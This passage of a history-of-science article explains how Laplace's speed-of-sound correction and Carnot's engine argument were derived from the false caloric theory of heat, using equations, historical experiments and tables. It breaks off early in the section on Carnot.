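# Correct results derived from the false caloric theory of heat

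## What the caloric theory said and where it was false

The caloric theory was the leading account of heat in Europe from the 1780s until about 1850. According to the theory, heat is a weightless fluid, called caloric, that permeates all bodies, flows from hot bodies to cold ones, and cannot be created or destroyed. No such fluid exists. Heat is energy moving from one body to another, and it is not conserved, since an engine turns some of it into work and friction turns work into heat.

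Although the caloric theory was false, physicists used it to derive two results that are still in textbooks. In 1816 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used it to correct Isaac Newton's formula for the speed of sound. In 1824 Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, used it to find the limit on how much work any engine can get from heat. Whether this was luck depends on which of the theory's claims the two derivations needed.

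### Where the theory came from

Thermometers were in use before anyone had a clear idea of what they measure. Some early users said heat, and most were vague. Between 1756 and 1766, Joseph Black, a chemist at Glasgow, distinguished temperature, the intensity that a thermometer registers, from the quantity of heat in a body. He liked to illustrate the difference with mercury. When water at 100 degrees is mixed with an equal volume of mercury at 150, the mixture settles at 120, below the midpoint of 125. The mercury cools by 30 degrees while the water warms by only 20, so the same quantity of heat changes the temperature of mercury more than that of an equal volume of water. Each substance has its own specific heat, the quantity of heat needed to warm a unit of it by one degree.

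In *Heat* (1987), Fenby recounts that Black hung equal masses of ice and ice-cold water in a warm room. The water warmed at about 14°F an hour, while the ice took about ten hours to melt and stayed at the freezing point throughout. If both drew heat from the room at the same rate, the melting ice absorbed enough heat to warm the same mass of water by 140°F. Black called this heat latent because a thermometer does not register it. He got a similar figure by mixing ice with boiling water, and the two figures average 5.9 kilojoules per mole, against a modern value of 6.0.

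That measurement does not depend on what heat is. Black leaned towards the view that heat is a material fluid, but he insisted that one could measure it without settling the question.

The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier became interested in heat through his work on gases. Morris traces the idea through manuscripts of 1766, 1772 and 1773 in *Lavoisier and the Caloric Theory*. Lavoisier wanted to know how a solid can hold air in a six-hundredth of the space that the same air fills when free. He proposed that air is a compound of some base with "matter of fire", and that it gives up the fire when a solid absorbs the air. By April 1773 he had extended this to all substances, which he thought were solid, liquid or vapour according to how much fire had combined with them. Lavoisier's colleague Louis-Bernard Guyton de Morveau probably invented the name *calorique*, which appeared in the French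 chemists' new nomenclature of 1787.

Laplace and Lavoisier designed an ice calorimeter, which measures the heat a body releases by the mass of ice it melts. In the winter of 1782–83 they used it on solids, liquids, chemical reactions and a guinea pig.

### Four layers

The finished theory contains four layers, which later generations could keep or discard separately:

1. The fluid. Caloric is a material substance whose particles repel one another and cling to the particles of ordinary matter.
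2. Conservation of heat. Heat is neither created nor destroyed, so an engine gives out all the heat it takes in.
3. Heat as a state function. A state function is a quantity fixed by a body's present condition, such as its volume and temperature, whatever its history. Calorists took the heat in a body to be one.
4. The measured quantities: temperatures, specific heats and latent heats.

The first three claims are distinct. If heat is a fluid made of indestructible particles, then heat is conserved, but heat could be conserved without being such a fluid. Fenby points out that people on both sides of the argument about the nature of heat assumed conservation, usually without saying so. In their memoir of 1783, Lavoisier and Laplace also described a mechanical hypothesis, in which heat is the *vis viva* (mass times velocity squared) of invisibly small moving particles. Physicists of the day took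 *vis viva* to be conserved, so this hypothesis also implied that heat is conserved. A physicist who rejected the fluid could therefore still wrongly assume that heat is conserved in an engine.

Conservation of caloric does not by itself make heat a state function. Two samples of air at the same volume and temperature might hold different amounts of caloric, if more of it were latent in one than in the other. Calorists also had to assume that this never happens, and they rarely argued for that assumption.

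### What the fluid explained

According to the caloric theory, a cup of tea cools because the caloric in it pushes itself out into the cooler air until the push is equal on both sides. A metal rod lengthens in a fire because the caloric entering it forces the particles of metal apart. Votsis and Schurz (2012), in *A frame-theoretic analysis of two rival conceptions of heat*, compare this account of expansion with the modern one, in which added heat makes the particles move faster and raises the pressure inside the body. They find the same chain of dependence in both accounts, which differ only in what does the pushing. More heat increases the outward push, which increases the volume.

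In his 1789 textbook *Elements of Chemistry*, Lavoisier explained melting and boiling as the effects of two opposing forces. In his account, the particles of a body attract one another and caloric pushes them apart. The body is solid while the attraction is stronger, turns liquid when caloric weakens the attraction's hold, and becomes a gas when more caloric is added. Lavoisier added that atmospheric pressure keeps the particles of a liquid from flying apart at once.

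This does not cover Black's discovery that melting ice takes in heat without getting warmer. To explain it, calorists supposed that caloric could be either "sensible", in which case it affects a thermometer, or "latent", in which case it has combined with the particles of the body and does not. Votsis and Schurz call this ad hoc, and it is hard to disagree, because the word "latent" mostly restates the observation. Black had no independent evidence that caloric combined with the particles and no account of how it did so.

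The same distinction between latent and sensible caloric worked better for air, which warms when compressed, as in a bicycle pump. Calorists said that a gas holds a large store of latent caloric between its particles, and that compression forces some of it out as sensible caloric, as a hand squeezes water from a sponge. On this account, the air takes the caloric back and cools when it expands again. Truesdell (1980), in *The Tragicomical History of Thermodynamics 1822-1854*, quotes a careful version written by the mathematician James Ivory in 1827. Ivory said that when heat enters air and makes it warm and expand, one part raises the temperature, while the other unites with the air during the expansion and is "again extricated from it when the volume decreases."

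### What one can calculate without the fluid

Ivory's two parts go straight into an equation, and the equation needs no caloric. A few definitions come first.

By about 1820 physicists agreed that the pressure $p$, volume $V$ and temperature $T$ of a body of gas obey, very nearly, the ideal gas law:

$$pV = RT$$

Here $T$ is the temperature measured from absolute zero, and $R$ is a constant for the given body of gas. A change is isothermal if it happens at constant temperature, and adiabatic if no heat enters or leaves during it. A gas has one specific heat at constant volume, $C_V$, and a larger one at constant pressure, $C_p$, which applies when the gas expands as it warms. The ratio $C_p/C_V$ is written γ (gamma) and is about 1.40 for air. The latent heat of expansion, Λ, is the heat that a gas absorbs per unit of added volume when it expands at constant temperature.

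The heat $dQ$ that a gas absorbs in any small, gradual change is then

$$dQ = \Lambda\,dV + C_V\,dT$$

According to Truesdell, all the pioneers of thermodynamics assumed this equation, whatever else they believed about heat. William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the phrase "without hypothesis" for reasoning that relied only on this equation and the relation between pressure, volume and temperature.

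It takes one further step to find Λ. When a gas warms at constant pressure, the ideal gas law makes its volume grow by $V/T$ for each degree, so that $C_p = C_V + \Lambda V/T$. Rearranged, this gives

$$\Lambda = (\gamma - 1)\,C_V\,\frac{T}{V}$$

In an adiabatic compression, $dQ = 0$, so the first equation becomes $dT = -(\Lambda/C_V)\,dV$. Since Λ and $C_V$ are both positive, the temperature rises as the volume falls. Substituting the value of Λ shows that air at 300 kelvin (27°C) warms by 0.4 × 300 × 0.01, or 1.2 degrees, when it loses one per cent of its volume.

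So the warming of compressed air, the phenomenon that latent caloric explained best, follows from the fourth layer alone. The picture of the sponge may well have helped people find the equation, but the calculation does not use it.

### One gas, two routes

The same equation shows what is wrong with the second and third layers. One mole of air occupies about 25 litres at atmospheric pressure and 300 kelvin, and its specific heats are close to $C_V$ = 20.8 and $C_p$ = 29.1 joules per degree. Here are two ways to double its volume so that it ends at the original temperature and half the original pressure.

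| | Expand, then cool | Cool, then expand |
|---|---|---|
| First step | Warm to 600 K at constant pressure; volume doubles; +8,730 J | Cool to 150 K at constant volume; pressure halves; −3,120 J |
| Second step | Cool to 300 K at constant volume; −6,240 J | Warm to 300 K at constant pressure; volume doubles; +4,365 J |
| Net heat absorbed | 2,490 J | 1,245 J |

Both routes take the gas from the same initial state to the same final state, but the gas absorbs twice as much heat by the first route as by the second. The initial and final states do not determine how much heat the gas absorbs, so heat is not a state function.

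The gas absorbs different amounts of heat by the two routes because it does different amounts of work. It does 2,490 joules by the first route, where it pushes a piston outwards at full atmospheric pressure, and 1,245 joules by the second, where it pushes at half that pressure. The energy of the gas, unlike the heat it absorbs, depends only on its present state. The change in energy equals the heat absorbed minus the work done, which here is zero by either route. Fenby remarks that much eighteenth-century writing on heat becomes decidedly modern if one reads "energy" for "heat".

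The same example shows that heat is not conserved. If the gas goes out by the first route and comes back by the second in reverse, it returns to its original state, having absorbed 2,490 joules of heat and given back 1,245. On the caloric theory, the missing 1,245 joules would still have to exist as heat, in the gas or somewhere else, but they were transferred to the piston as work.

Carnot assumed that there is a heat function, written $H(V,T)$ in Truesdell's notation, whose rates of change with volume and temperature are Λ and $C_V$. Calculus then requires Λ to change with temperature at the same rate as $C_V$ changes with volume. For a gas with constant specific heats, however, the first rate is $R/V$ and the second is zero. The caloric theory can avoid this contradiction only if the specific heat of a gas varies with its density by exactly the right amount, and the specific heat of real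 air hardly varies with density.

A principle that Lavoisier and Laplace stated in 1783 could also be taken as support for the theory. It held that all the changes in heat that a system undergoes in changing its state recur in reverse when it returns to its original state. Truesdell proves that this is true of any gas that obeys the equation for $dQ$ if the gas returns by the same path, but the principle as worded also covers returns by a different path, for which it is false.

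Careful experimenters missed this mostly because nearly all eighteenth-century calorimetry dealt with processes that do hardly any mechanical work. When hot mercury warms cold water in a jar, or ice melts in a calorimeter, the heat that one body loses is the heat that the other gains, so treating heat as conserved gives correct results.

The jar of mercury and water also illustrates the difference between a valid argument and a sound one. Suppose a calorist argues that heat is an indestructible fluid, that none of it leaves the jar, and that the water therefore gains whatever heat the mercury loses. The argument is valid, because its conclusion must be true if its premises are. It is not sound, because a sound argument must also have true premises, and the first premise here is false. An unsound argument does not guarantee that its conclusion is true, but the conclusion can still be true,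 as it is here.

### Why Rumford did not finish it

Conservation of heat seems least plausible in the case of friction, and people knew this early. In *An Inquiry concerning the Source of the Heat*, read to the Royal Society in January 1798, Rumford (the American-born physicist Benjamin Thompson) described the heat produced by boring cannon. In the best-known trial, the subject of Schubert's *Rumford's Experimental Challenge to Caloric Theory* (2024), metal grinding on metal brought eight kilograms of water to the boil. The heat kept coming for as long as the boring went on, whereas a fluid that a body contains in a fixed amount should run out.

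Calorists could reply to Rumford that grinding might release latent caloric from the metal, just as compression releases it from air. Popular histories often leave this out; the Linda Hall Library, for one, describes Rumford as "demolishing" the theory. Refuting the calorists required showing that more heat came out than the metal could have held, and nobody knew how much it could hold. Estimates of the total heat in a body were tied to estimates of absolute zero, which were very inaccurate. The chemists Johan Gadolin and Adair Crawford had put it at about −1,400°F and −1,500°F, but it is actually −460°F. Lavoisier and Laplace got five values that disagreed, and noted that an error of one part in forty in their specific heats would account for the whole spread.

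There was also no adequate theory to replace caloric, which Votsis and Schurz consider the more important reason. They argue that the theory of heat as motion was still largely undeveloped in the early nineteenth century and could not match what caloric already explained. Rumford had shown that work produces heat, but he gave no fixed rate of conversion between them, which James Joule measured in the 1840s. When Laplace published his correction to the speed of sound in 1816, caloric was still the ordinary working theory of French physics.

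## Laplace's correction to the speed of sound

Sound travels through air as a train of small compressions and expansions. How fast it travels depends on how stiff the air is, meaning how much its pressure rises when it becomes slightly denser. If $c$ is the speed of sound and $\rho$ the density of the air, then for ordinary sounds

$$c^2 = \frac{dp}{d\rho}$$

This relation comes from mechanics and holds regardless of what heat is. Calculating the speed of sound from it requires knowing how pressure changes with density inside a sound wave, which depends on how the temperature changes.

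Newton's formula, in the second book of the *Principia*, amounts to assuming that pressure is proportional to density. Air obeys that rule (Boyle's law) at constant temperature, so Newton in effect treated sound as isothermal. The pressure then rises with density at the rate $p/\rho$, and

$$c^2 = \frac{p}{\rho}$$

Newton's formula gives a speed of about 282 metres per second at 6 °C. Members of the French Academy of Sciences measured the speed at that temperature in 1738, over distances of up to 31 kilometres, and got 337. Newton's figure is about a sixth below the measured speed. In an 1823 article in Gay-Lussac and Arago's *Annales de chimie et de physique*, the mathematician Siméon Denis Poisson called the gap a fifth because he divided it by the calculated speed.

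Newton knew about the discrepancy and tried to explain it, but what chemists later learned about air showed that his explanation was wrong. Whewell, a Victorian historian of science, recounts that Joseph-Louis Lagrange and Leonhard Euler reworked the mathematics of sound from 1759 onwards and arrived at the same formula. Lagrange noticed that the calculated speed would match the measured one if pressure rose a little faster than density, but he had no physical reason to think it did.

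### Biot and Poisson

Laplace suggested to his protégé Jean-Baptiste Biot, who published the idea, that Newton had miscalculated the speed of sound by ignoring the warming of air under rapid compression. British, Swiss and German scientists had known of this warming since the 1770s, but the news had only recently reached France, according to Robert Fox's *Pierre Simon Marquis De Laplace* (2008). Hot air exerts more pressure than cold air at the same density, so a compression that also warms the air meets more resistance than Newton allowed for.

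Biot worked this out in 1802. He supposed that when the density of the air rises by a small fraction $s$, the warming raises the pressure by a further fraction $ks$, where $k$ is some constant. The total rise is $(1+k)s$, and so

$$c^2 = (1+k)\,\frac{p}{\rho}$$

Biot could not calculate $k$, and Truesdell points out that Biot also left out the idea that would have let him do so. He wrote that compressed air turns some latent heat into sensible heat, but he did not add that the air keeps all of it during a vibration, and without that condition the amount of warming cannot be determined.

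Poisson obtained the same formula in a memoir of 1808 and used the measured speed of sound to calculate that $k$ had to be 0.4254 at 6 °C. This implied that air must warm by one degree when it loses 1/116 of its volume. No one had measured that warming. The modern figure is about 1/112, so Poisson's inference was good, but it could not serve as evidence for the formula he had used to derive it.

*A critique of Sadi Carnot's work and a mathematical theory* (2013) describes how Carnot later took the figure of 1/116 from Poisson as experimental data and deduced from it that the ratio of the specific heats of air is 1 + 116/267, or 1.43. The figure had actually been calculated from the 1738 speed of sound, so Carnot's ratio was derived from that speed too.

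Biot found one piece of independent evidence for this warming in 1807, when he showed that sound passes through a saturated vapour, one on the point of condensing. If compression did not warm the vapour, each compression in the wave would turn some of it to liquid and the sound would die out. As Fox notes, this confirmed that some warming must occur, but not how much.

### The argument of 1816

Laplace published his own account in a short note read to the Academy in December 1816. Laplace, in *On the Speed of Sound in Air and Water*, argued in this order:

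1. When air warms at constant pressure, only part of the caloric it receives raises its temperature. The rest becomes latent and makes the air expand.
2. The latent part comes out again when one compresses the air back to its original volume.
3. In a sound wave, this heat raises the temperature of the air and then spreads into the surroundings, but so slowly that during one vibration practically none escapes.
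4. Two neighbouring molecules therefore repel each other more strongly as they approach, both because they are closer together and because they are hotter.
5. Newton counted only the effect of closeness. The effect of heat makes the air stiffer and the sound faster.

Laplace then reported that he had put this into the equation and arrived at a theorem: the true speed is Newton's speed multiplied by the square root of the ratio of the two specific heats of air. In symbols,

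$$c^2 = \gamma\,\frac{p}{\rho}$$

This is the formula in today's textbooks. Laplace published no derivation of it, but Fox reconstructs one, based partly on an 1822 paper. The reconstruction takes only a few lines and closely fits the five steps.

Suppose a mass of air at absolute temperature $T$ loses a small fraction $x$ of its volume. To grow by the fraction $x$ at constant pressure, it would have to warm by $xT$ degrees, and this would take a quantity of heat $C_p xT$. Warming alone accounts for $C_V xT$ of that. The remainder, $(C_p - C_V)xT$, is the latent caloric that goes with the expansion. When the air shrinks by $x$, the same amount comes out. Since none of it escapes, it warms the air by

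$$\frac{(C_p - C_V)\,xT}{C_V} = (\gamma - 1)\,xT$$

The pressure rises by the fraction $x$ because the air is denser and by a further $(\gamma - 1)x$ because it is hotter, so Biot's unknown $k$ is $\gamma - 1$. The total rise is $\gamma x$, which makes the air $\gamma$ times as stiff as Newton supposed.

Part of this argument is false. Air warms when compressed because whatever compresses it does work on it, not because latent caloric emerges from it. Laplace also wrote that the quantity of heat between two neighbouring molecules stays the same during a vibration. A calorist would take this to mean that no heat enters or leaves, but the two statements differ, because compression raises the energy in the air even though no heat enters. The calculation uses only the statement that no heat enters or leaves, which is true.

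That statement is the argument's central physical claim, and it is easy to check with modern figures. In a note of 1,000 vibrations a second, the hot and cold regions are about 17 centimetres apart and change places every half a millisecond. In that time, heat spreads roughly a tenth of a millimetre through air.

Laplace gave the shortness of the vibration as the reason, and in 1823 he put it at less than a sixtieth of a second. The distance heat must travel also matters. In a note of 20 vibrations a second, heat has fifty times as long to spread as in a note of 1,000, but it still covers less than a millimetre, and the hot and cold regions are more than eight metres apart. Low notes are therefore closer to adiabatic than high ones. *Parametric invariance* (2022) makes the general point that neither slowness nor quickness distinguishes an adiabatic process.

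The claim that the latent heat comes out again in full is false for large changes in volume. In the previous section, the two routes for doubling the volume of a gas differed by a factor of two in the heat absorbed. For small changes, the error almost disappears. If air expands by a small fraction $x$ at constant pressure and is then compressed back at constant temperature, the heat that comes out differs from the heat that went into the expansion by a fraction of only about $x/2$. The sound waves of ordinary speech change the volume of the air by less than one part in a million.

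### The numbers

Laplace compared his theorem with experiment at 6 °C. Newton's formula gave him 282.42 metres per second. He multiplied this by √γ, using a γ of 1.5 that he calculated from measurements of the specific heat of air, and reported a corrected speed of 345.45. The academicians of 1738 had measured 337.18. The product of 282.42 and √1.5 is 345.9, so there is a small error in either his arithmetic or the printing.

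The prediction was therefore about 2.5 per cent too high, whereas Newton's had been 16 per cent too low. Laplace thought the remaining difference might be experimental error. He also worked backwards from the measured speed, as Poisson had done, and found that γ would have to be 1.4254. He suggested that sound might be the most accurate way to measure γ, because measuring it directly was so hard.

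Laplace was nearly right about this. The modern value of γ for air is 1.40, and the speed of sound at 6 °C is about 335 metres per second. The 1738 measurement was about two metres per second too high.

Testing the formula independently requires a value of γ that comes neither from sound nor from doubtful assumptions about heat. Nicolas Clément and Charles Desormes published an experiment in 1819 that could supply one, although they had designed it for another purpose. They pumped a little air out of a 28-litre glass flask and let the rest settle at room temperature. Then they opened a tap for a moment. Outside air rushed in and compressed the air already there, and they closed the tap as soon as the pressures were equal. The compression had warmed the air inside, so its pressure fell as it cooled.

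Suppose, for example, that the air in the flask starts 14 millimetres of mercury below atmospheric pressure and ends 4 millimetres below it. The sudden compression raised the pressure by 14 millimetres, but the same compression at constant temperature would have raised it by only 10. The ratio of the two rises, 1.4, is γ.

Laplace got 1.354 from the real figures. Joseph Louis Gay-Lussac and Jean-Joseph Welter improved the experiment and reached 1.3748 in 1822. Both values are too low, probably because some heat leaked into the glass before the experimenters could close the tap.

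The small shortfall showed up in measurements of sound. In *On the Theoretical Investigation of the Velocity of Sound* (1830), Simons compared the formula with 28 timings of gunfire that the Dutch physicists Gerard Moll and Albert van Beek made in 1823 over 17,669 metres. With Gay-Lussac and Welter's γ, the calculated speed was too low every time, by about five metres per second on average. With the value of 1.421 that Pierre Louis Dulong published in 1829, some calculated speeds were too high and others too low.

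Simons took this as a success for Dulong. *Sound*, an article in the 1842 edition of the *Encyclopaedia Britannica*, objected that Dulong had got his 1.421 from an average of earlier measurements of the speed of sound in open air, and called the comparison "reasoning in a circle". The objection is fair, because Dulong's figure shows that different measurements of the speed agree with one another but cannot test the formula that connects the speed with specific heats.

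The table gives the speed of sound at 6 °C for each value of γ, using Laplace's figure of 282.42 for the speed from Newton's formula. The measured speed is 337.18.

| Source of γ | γ | Speed (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| Newton's formula, no correction | 1 | 282.4 |
| Clément and Desormes | 1.354 | 328.6 |
| Gay-Lussac and Welter | 1.3748 | 331.1 |
| Modern value | 1.40 | 334.2 |
| Dulong, from the speed of sound | 1.421 | 336.7 |
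| Laplace in 1816 | 1.5 | 345.9 |

The flask experiments are the main evidence for Laplace's formula, because they measure γ without using sound and their values remove most of Newton's error. Laplace's value of 1.5 and Clément and Desormes's 1.354 both give speeds about two and a half per cent away from the measured one, but Laplace reached his by a bad argument, explained below.

### The formula without caloric

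The full proof that Laplace later published relied on caloric much more heavily than his note of 1816 had. In the 1823 version, which went into his *Celestial Mechanics*, each molecule of a gas retains caloric, and the particles of caloric repel one another. Laplace derived the pressure of the gas from these repulsions. He also assumed that heat is a state function, so that the heat in a unit mass of gas is a function $H$ of its pressure and density.

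The second of these assumptions leads to the formula quickly. If the gas warms at constant pressure, its density falls; if it warms at constant density, its pressure rises. Using the ideal gas law to say by how much, one finds

$$C_p = -\frac{\rho}{T}\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial \rho}, \qquad C_V = \frac{p}{T}\,\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}$$

In a sound wave $H$ does not change, so any effect of density on $H$ must cancel the effect of pressure:

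$$\frac{\partial H}{\partial p}\,dp + \frac{\partial H}{\partial \rho}\,d\rho = 0$$

Replacing the two derivatives by the specific heats gives $dp/d\rho = \gamma p/\rho$, which is Laplace's formula.

The repelling particles do not appear in those lines. Poisson noticed this at once, and in 1823 he set out to prove the formula from the experimentally established properties of gases, so that it would not depend on any particular explanation of them.

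Poisson followed a small quantity of air through three steps. It warms slightly at constant pressure and expands. A sudden compression then returns it to its original volume and warms it further. Finally it cools at constant volume to its original temperature. Since the air ends as it began, Poisson argued, it must have given out exactly as much heat as it took in. If the air warms by $a$ degrees in the first step and by $b$ in the second, this means that

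$$C_p\,a = C_V\,(a + b)$$

so $b = (\gamma - 1)a$. That is the amount of warming needed for Laplace's formula.

This proof does not need the fluid, but it still assumes that heat is conserved, which is false. When $a$ is one degree, one mole of air at 300 kelvin takes in 29.10 joules at constant pressure. The compression warms it by a further 0.40 degrees, and it gives out 29.12 joules as it cools. The extra 0.02 joules is the net work done on the gas. Poisson's equation is therefore wrong by less than one part in a thousand. This error shrinks in proportion to the size of the steps, so it makes no difference for the tiny changes he was considering.

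One can also do without the conservation of heat altogether. The previous section gave the equation for the heat that a gas absorbs in a small change, $dQ = \Lambda\,dV + C_V\,dT$, which rests on nothing but the measurement of heat and temperature. The ideal gas law lets us rewrite it in terms of pressure and density:

$$dQ = C_V\,T\,\frac{dp}{p} - C_p\,T\,\frac{d\rho}{\rho}$$

The first term is the heat needed to raise the pressure at constant density. The second is the heat that comes out when the density rises at constant pressure, which requires the gas to cool. In a sound wave no heat enters or leaves, so $dQ = 0$ and

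$$\frac{dp}{d\rho} = \frac{C_p}{C_V}\,\frac{p}{\rho} = \gamma\,\frac{p}{\rho}$$

Truesdell concludes that Laplace's theory of sound "is independent of the Caloric Theory of heat". Nothing in the derivation implies that heat is a fluid, that the quantity of heat never changes, or that a body contains a definite amount of it. The derivation also uses no relation between heat and work, so it is equally independent of the theory that replaced caloric. Calorists and their opponents agreed on everything it requires. The formula passed into modern physics unaltered because it depends on neither theory.

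Fox credits Poisson with freeing Laplace's work of its more suspect elements. Truesdell agrees that Poisson removed the molecules and their caloric, but thinks he missed the main point, because the heat function $H$ is just as superfluous as the particles. (Premises like these, which an argument states but doesn't need, are idle premises.) The earliest explicit proof from calorimetry alone that Truesdell could find is one Ferdinand Reech published in 1868, long after physicists had given up caloric.

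In the same year, 1823, Poisson carried the result further. If γ is constant, the last equation integrates to

$$pV^\gamma = \text{constant}$$

for any adiabatic change, large or small. Gay-Lussac and Welter had found γ practically constant for air between about a fifth of an atmosphere and two atmospheres, and between −20 and 40 °C. *Parametric invariance* notes that Poisson derived this law by treating heat as a state function and that it nevertheless remains valid.

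Since no heat flows in an adiabatic change, it should be possible to derive the law without mentioning heat. Bellan's *A microscopic, mechanical derivation for the adiabatic gas relation* does this by following a single particle that bounces between a fixed wall and a moving one. If the moving wall advances slowly, each bounce makes the particle a little faster, and its speed multiplied by the distance between the walls stays constant. When the distance halves, the speed doubles, so the particle hits each wall four times as often and twice as hard, and the average force on the wall is eight times as great. This gives $pV^\gamma$ = constant with γ = 3, the value for a gas whose particles can move only back and forth along one line. On this account, heat is molecular motion, which the calorists denied, but the adiabatic law still follows.

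### Where the 1.5 came from

The argument so far does not depend on the false parts of the caloric theory, but they mattered in 1816, when Laplace needed a value for γ. Experimenters could measure the specific heat of a gas at constant pressure, but not yet directly at constant volume. Laplace therefore made a further assumption. He supposed, "like many physicists", that at constant pressure the heat contained in a mass of air is proportional to its volume.

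His note gives the result without the working, but the steps are easy to fill in. On his assumption the heat in a mass of air is $a(p)\,V$, where $a$ is the heat per unit volume and depends only on the pressure. If the air warms at constant pressure, $V$ grows in proportion to the temperature. If it warms at constant volume, $p$ does. The two specific heats are therefore

$$C_p = \frac{aV}{T}, \qquad C_V = \frac{V}{T}\,p\,\frac{da}{dp}$$

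and their ratio is

$$\gamma = \frac{dp/p}{da/a}$$

So one must compare equal volumes of air at two pressures and divide the fractional difference in pressure by the fractional difference in heat. The total heat in a gas cannot be measured, but on Laplace's assumption it is proportional to the heat that a given volume gives out when it cools through a given temperature range.

François Delaroche and Jacques-Étienne Bérard had made this comparison for a prize competition of the Institut de France and published it in 1813. They cooled equal volumes of air by about 80 degrees, one at atmospheric pressure and the other at 1.36 times that pressure. According to Laplace's summary, the denser air gave out 1.24 times as much heat. Laplace divided the proportional increase in pressure, 0.36, by the proportional increase in heat, 0.24, and got 1.5.

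The figure of 1.24 was wrong. A given volume holds 1.36 times as much air at 1.36 times the pressure, and the specific heat of a gram of air hardly depends on pressure, so the denser sample should have given out about 1.36 times as much heat. Mendoza (1990), in *Delaroche and Bérard and experimental error*, calls the effect spurious and quotes Fox as judging the error, although under 10 per cent, to be among the most influential in the study of heat.

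If we put the correct ratio into Laplace's own method, the answer is

$$\gamma = \frac{0.36}{0.36} = 1$$

and the correction vanishes. Laplace would have been left with Newton's speed. With accurate measurements his method always gives this result, whatever pressures one chooses. It could produce a correction to the speed of sound only because Delaroche and Bérard had made a mistake.

The table shows how much depended on the size of that mistake. These are calculations from Laplace's figures for a pressure ratio of 1.36.

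| Heat ratio | γ by Laplace's method | Speed at 6 °C (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.20 | 1.80 | 378.9 |
| 1.24 (Delaroche and Bérard) | 1.50 | 345.9 |
| 1.25 | 1.44 | 338.9 |
| 1.30 | 1.20 | 309.4 |
| 1.36 (correct) | 1 | 282.4 |

A change of a few per cent in the measured heat shifts the predicted speed from well above the true value to well below it. Fox calls the closeness of Laplace's 1.5 to the required value "quite fortuitous", and the table supports his judgment.

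Laplace treated a 36 per cent rise in pressure as if it were very small. If γ is constant, the exact form of his relation is $1.24 = 1.36^{1/\gamma}$, which gives γ = 1.429 and a speed of 337.7 metres per second, within about half a metre per second of the 1738 measurement. This more careful calculation would have been even more misleading, because it would have produced almost perfect agreement from a false assumption and a faulty experiment.

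Laplace wrote that the small discrepancy in his numbers "unarguably" established latent heat as the cause of the gap between Newton's speed of sound and the observed one. The warming of compressed air does cause this gap, but the agreement in his numbers was no evidence of this cause, because his calculation had no reliable connection with the true value of γ. The flask experiments later provided better support. According to Fox, contemporaries do not seem to have questioned Laplace's treatment, and Gay-Lussac and Welter's value only confirmed a result that was already generally accepted.

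### The specific heats that would not vary

Accurate data wreck Laplace's method because, as the previous section showed, the specific heats of a gas cannot both be constant if heat is a state function. Truesdell writes the condition they must satisfy in terms of pressure and density:

$$C_p - C_V + p\,\frac{\partial C_p}{\partial p} + \rho\,\frac{\partial C_V}{\partial \rho} = 0$$

If the specific heats were constant, the last two terms would be zero, γ would be 1, and Newton's formula for the speed of sound would be correct. A calorist who accepts Laplace's correction must therefore conclude that at least one of the specific heats varies with pressure or density.

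The derivation of the speed of sound does not depend on the caloric theory's false assumption that a gas absorbs the same amount of heat along every route between two states. It only requires knowing what happens in a small change during which no heat flows. The equation for the specific heats does depend on the assumption, because it comes from comparing the heat absorbed along different routes between the same two states.

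In 1823 Laplace chose what he called the simplest heat function compatible with a constant γ. It makes both specific heats fall as the pressure rises, in proportion to $p^{1/\gamma - 1}$. With γ at 1.4, the specific heat of air would be 18 per cent lower at two atmospheres than at one, and nearly 50 per cent lower at ten. Very thin air would have a very large specific heat.

The same faulty experiment seemed to confirm this. Laplace's rule implies that the specific heat of air falls by 8.4 per cent at 1.36 times atmospheric pressure. Delaroche and Bérard's figures give a fall of 8.8 per cent, but the real change is close to zero. Mendoza notes that calorists could also use the supposed fall to explain why compressed air gets hot. If dense air needs less heat for each degree, the caloric already in it will bring it to a higher temperature.

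A few people were suspicious. John Herapath, who had proposed an early theory of gases as moving particles, doubted Delaroche and Bérard's results in a footnote to his translation of one of Poisson's papers. Meikle, a British critic of Laplace, argued from 1826 that Laplace and Poisson had not followed their own premises through. He claimed that the heat function could take only one form, in which the specific heat at constant volume is inversely proportional to the absolute temperature. The *Britannica* article repeats the complaint.

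Truesdell shows that Meikle's claim holds only if the specific heat at constant volume depends on temperature alone. Still, Meikle saw that a constant γ tightly limits the specific heats a calorist can assume, and he came close to the real difficulty. He thought that Laplace and Poisson had applied the caloric theory badly, not that the theory itself was at fault. Truesdell says that he was the first to publish, in 1973, the simple statement that the theory rules out constant specific heats for an ideal gas.

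Truesdell blames the delay on Laplace's writing, describing the main assumption as "well buried" under 21 pages of calculation. That explanation is reasonable, but the measurements must have mattered at least as much. A reader who found the prediction in Laplace's pages would have checked it against the best data available and found that they agreed.

Victor Regnault's measurements, announced in 1853 and published in full in 1862, contradicted Laplace's rule for specific heats. He found that the specific heat of air does not depend on its density and stays the same between −30 and 200 °C. Laplace's formula for the speed of sound was unaffected, because it holds whether or not the specific heats of a gas vary.

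## Carnot's argument for a limit on heat engines

One can derive Laplace's formula for the speed of sound without assuming that heat is conserved, but the proof Sadi Carnot published eight years later fails if one removes that assumption without replacing it.

### The question of 1824

By the 1820s steam engines were draining England's coal mines and driving ships, but nobody had a general theory of them. In his short book *Reflections on the motive power of heat* (1824), Carnot complained that attempts to improve the engines were "directed almost by chance". He asked whether there is a limit to the work one can get from heat, and whether some other substance, such as air or alcohol vapour, would do better than steam.

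Carnot called work "motive power" and measured it as a weight multiplied by the height to which an engine could raise it. He asked how much work a fixed quantity of heat can do when it passes between bodies at two fixed temperatures, and whether the amount depends on the substance that carries the heat. For example, enough heat to melt a kilogram of ice might pass from a body at 100 °C to a body at 0 °C.

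Most writers on engines studied them one part at a time. Norton (2021), in *How Analogy Helped Create the New Science of Thermodynamics*, compares Carnot's book with Thomas Tredgold's *The Steam Engine* of 1827, which was long a standard work. Tredgold gave separate advice on boilers, furnaces and the width of steam pipes, and spent much of a 62-page section on the properties of different liquids before concluding that water was best. Carnot instead wanted principles that would hold for "all imaginable heat-engines".

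### Work from a fall of heat

Carnot began by following the heat through a steam engine. Burning coal heats the boiler, and steam carries caloric from the boiler into the cylinder and pushes the piston. The steam then goes to the condenser, where cold water takes up the caloric. In Carnot's view, this water ends up as warm as if the furnace had heated it directly, even though the caloric has done work along the way. He concluded that an engine does work by carrying caloric from a warm body to a cold one, without consuming any of it.

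An engine therefore needs something cold as well as something hot. If everything around us were as hot as the furnace, the steam could not condense and the heat would be useless. Some engines have no condenser and release their steam straight into the air, but Carnot pointed out that the atmosphere then serves as the condenser.

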